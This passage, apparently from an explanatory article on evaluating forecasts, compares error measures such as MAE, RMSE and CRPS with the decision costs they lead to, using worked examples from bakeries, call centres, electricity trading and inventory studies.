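Croston's method had an MAE 21% higher than XGBoost's but the lowest cost of any method. Within a scenario, cost had an average correlation of −0.16 with MAE and −0.06 with RMSE. With only seven methods per scenario, correlations this close to zero suggest that accuracy had little bearing on cost, not that worse forecasts save money. Fukuhara and colleagues tuned every method to minimise MAE, which favours forecasts near zero when demand is sparse. They also gave every part the same price and lead time, so a company with more varied parts might see a different pattern.

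In simulations on the M5 data, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, found that accuracy mattered most when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best one, especially for intermittent products and short lead times.

### What the forecaster thought might happen

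Two bakeries could both forecast 150 loaves, one nearly certain of it and the other expecting anything from 100 to 200. Their MAEs would be identical. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) from the lubricant example tells them apart, because it judges the whole predictive distribution. In the same form as the energy score, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ × E|X − X′|

The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws from the forecast, X and X′, so a forecast that expresses more uncertainty has more subtracted from its score. A single-number forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

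Suppose again that demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. All four forecasts below have a median of 150, so each has an expected absolute error of 25.

| Forecast distribution | Expected CRPS | 80% quantile | Expected cost of baking that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 for certain | 25.0 | 150 | $62.50 |
| Evenly spread from 140 to 160 | 22.0 | 156 | $54.40 |
| Evenly spread from 100 to 200 (correct) | 16.7 | 180 | $40.00 |
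| Evenly spread from 50 to 250 | 20.8 | 210 | $60.00 |

The correct distribution has the lowest CRPS and the lowest cost. The forecast that is too wide has a lower CRPS than the one that is too narrow, but it costs the bakery more. Because the CRPS averages over all quantiles, it in effect averages over users with every possible cost ratio. A user who knows their ratio should score the corresponding quantile directly.

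A simpler check is to count how often the outcomes fall inside the forecast intervals. *Error measures* gives an example in which 90 of 100 outcomes fall inside intervals meant to contain 95%. The test statistic is

(90 − 95)²/95 + (10 − 5)²/5 = 5.26

which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But forecasters can manipulate coverage. Four enormous intervals followed by a tiny one will contain about 80% of outcomes and help nobody. The CRPS penalises both the enormous intervals and the tiny one.

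### A spike that arrives one hour late

Suppose a call centre receives 10 calls in each of eight hours except hour 4, when it receives 50. One forecast predicts 50 calls in hour 5 and 10 in every other hour. Another predicts 10 calls in every hour.

| Measure | Spike one hour late | Flat line |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute errors | 40 in hour 4, 40 in hour 5 | 40 in hour 4 |
| MAE | 10 | 5 |
| RMSE | 20 | 14.1 |
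| Error in the eight-hour total | 0 | 40 |
| Error in the height of the peak | 0 | 40 |

A flat forecast that misses a spike entirely has half the MAE of a forecast that predicts the spike at the right height but too late, and it also has a lower RMSE. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty, because the late spike counts once as a missed peak and once as a false alarm. A manager who can keep extra staff on call for the afternoon would prefer the late spike, and comparing daily totals or peak heights would show its advantage. If the extra staff can work only in the predicted hour, the late spike is the worse forecast, and the MAE ranking is correct.

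Models that minimise MAE tend towards the flat line for the same reason. If the spike is equally likely to come in any of the eight hours, the median is 10 calls in each hour and the mean is 15, so both forecasts are flat. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) points out that point forecasts are therefore smoother than real series, and that this smoothness is mathematically correct. The line joins separate summaries of each hour, so it may not look like any actual day.

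By contrast, the one-hour-ahead naive forecast is the actual series shifted by one step, as Hewamalage and colleagues note, so it reproduces every spike exactly one period late. It can look very close on a plot of a long series, which is one reason they object to using plots as proof that a method works.

### Equally accurate models with different paths

Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much forecast paths differ among models with nearly equal accuracy. They trained 19 types of neural network on 11 data sets, with ten random seeds and several settings for each, and kept every model whose MASE on validation data was within 5% of the best. They then compared these models' forecasts on later test data.

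In principle, two models with the same MAE can forecast very different paths. If a model has an MAE of 2 over 100 forecasts, its absolute errors add up to 200, and all 200 could come from one forecast. Two such models could differ by 400 in that period, with one 200 too high and the other 200 too low. Albini and colleagues prove that this maximum difference grows in proportion to the number of horizons under MAE and to the square root of that number under MSE.

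The table gives their measured disagreement, averaged over the data sets. The last column shows how well the average gap between two forecasts at individual horizons predicts the difference between their paths.

| Aspect of the path | Largest gap between any two models at a typical origin | Average gap for the most different pair | Rank correlation with the gap at individual horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
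| Direction (share of steps on which the two move differently) | 84% | 57% | 0.09 to 0.26 |
| Shape (0% if perfectly correlated, 100% if opposite) | 86% | 52% | 0.16 to 0.47 |
| Timing (shift that aligns them best, as a share of the maximum) | 95% | 53% | 0.10 to 0.27 |

At one forecast origin, 75 of 173 near-optimal models predicted that Bitcoin's price would rise over the following week, and 98 predicted a fall. For electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models predicted that the next peak would come in the evening, and 167 predicted the following morning.

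The percentages in the table overstate how divided the models usually were. The first column compares the two most different models from a set that can number in the hundreds, and the direction measure counts a tiny rise against a tiny fall as complete disagreement. At a typical step, about 20% of the models moved against the majority (the maximum possible is 50%). The share was 41% for exchange rates, whose direction is close to unpredictable, and 8% for a collection of US economic indicators. When the data contain little information about direction, changing the error measure won't add any. The Queensland result is more troubling for a grid operator, because the timing of the peak determines when power stations must run, and the accuracy score doesn't help the operator choose between the two halves of the models.

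### Shape, level and the price of electricity

Battery owners buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, so they need to know the difference between prices more than their level. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, give an example with two periods. The actual prices are 5 and 10, the forecasts are 7 and 14, and buying and selling one unit costs 4 in total. The forecast difference of 7 exceeds the cost, so the battery trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. If the law caps prices at 10 and the owner therefore cuts the forecast of 14 to 10, the MAE falls from 3 to 1. But the forecast difference falls to 3, which is below the cost, so the battery stays idle and earns 0.

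On Indian market data, cutting forecasts to the cap cost almost nothing on days when it affected less than a quarter of the forecasts, but it cost one model 4.4% of the profit available with perfect foresight on days when it affected between a quarter and a half. Training models directly on trading decisions did not solve the problem. Over 1,158 test days, the best of five such models fell short of the perfect-foresight profit by 290,000 rupees per megawatt a year, compared with 243,000 for a simple average of three ordinary statistical forecasts.

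The pattern of errors also affects profit in *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (2026), which simulates a wind farm in western Denmark that can use its power to make hydrogen. When the errors in the price forecasts were independent from hour to hour, the hydrogen equipment stopped adding profit at an MAE of about €46 per megawatt-hour. When the errors came from repeating the previous hour's price, the equipment added profit up to an MAE of about €60.

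In a competition to schedule classes and batteries at an Australian university, accuracy seemed to matter more. In *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics*, Abolghasemi and Bean (2022) ran eight forecasts of the campus's electricity demand, plus the actual values, through the same scheduling program. MAE and energy cost had a correlation of 0.90. Much of that comes from the actual values, which serve as a perfect forecast and are far from the other forecasts on both measures. Without them, the correlation in the published figures is about 0.60. Two of the forecasts had an MAE of 68 but led to costs of 34,233 and 35,040. When Abolghasemi and Bean made forecasts by altering the actual values, those 50% too high and those 50% too low both had an MAE of 279, but the high ones led to a cost of 36,338 and the low ones 34,204. These costs are imprecise because the program could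 not find the exact optimum. Even the schedule based on perfect forecasts may have cost about 5% more than necessary.

The competition scored forecasts by MASE, with equal weight on each building and solar panel. *Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy Scheduling* (2022) attributes the weak link between that score and cost partly to one large building, which accounted for most of the cost. *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) makes a similar point about traffic lights. A 4% improvement in MAE does not help if it comes at junctions where the controller has no real alternative action.

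Profit is not always a better measure of forecast quality than error. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that batteries earned less on days with larger absolute and squared errors, which supports using either measure. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (2026) warns that battery profits may not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, since quite different price distributions can lead to the same trades. For example, the risk of buying in one hour and selling in another depends on the variance of the price difference, which is 100 both when the two prices each have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, and when they each have a variance of 50 and are uncorrelated.

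### Which forecast a decision needs

Perez-Diaz and colleagues distinguish four types of forecast: a single number for each period, a set of quantiles for each period, a full distribution for each period, and sample paths that each cover the whole horizon. Separate distributions for each period are not enough when a decision depends on several periods together.

Suppose an investor expects returns on each of the next two days to be normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, and wants the probability of losing more than 2% in total. If the two days' returns always move together, the probability is 16%. If they are independent, it is 8%, and if they always offset each other, it is zero. The daily forecasts, and therefore their MAE and CRPS, are the same in all three cases. Sample paths show how the returns move together, but about two-thirds of the pretrained forecasting models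 that Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed produce only a single number or a separate distribution for each period.

| Decision | Forecast that suffices | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Booking staff, when an hour too many costs as much as an hour too few | Median | MAE |
| Stocking a product for one day, with known unit costs | One quantile | Pinball loss |
| Setting alarm limits for a furnace's temperature, minute by minute | Quantiles or a distribution for each minute | CRPS |
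| Finding the chance that a week's deliveries exceed a warehouse's capacity | Sample paths | Energy score |
| Testing a plan against realistic scenarios | Sample paths | Energy score |

A forecaster can turn sample paths into any of the simpler types by summarising them period by period. Building sample paths from a simpler type requires an assumption about how the periods are related. If the decision depends only on a total, such as the week's deliveries, it is easier to forecast that total directly and score its quantiles.
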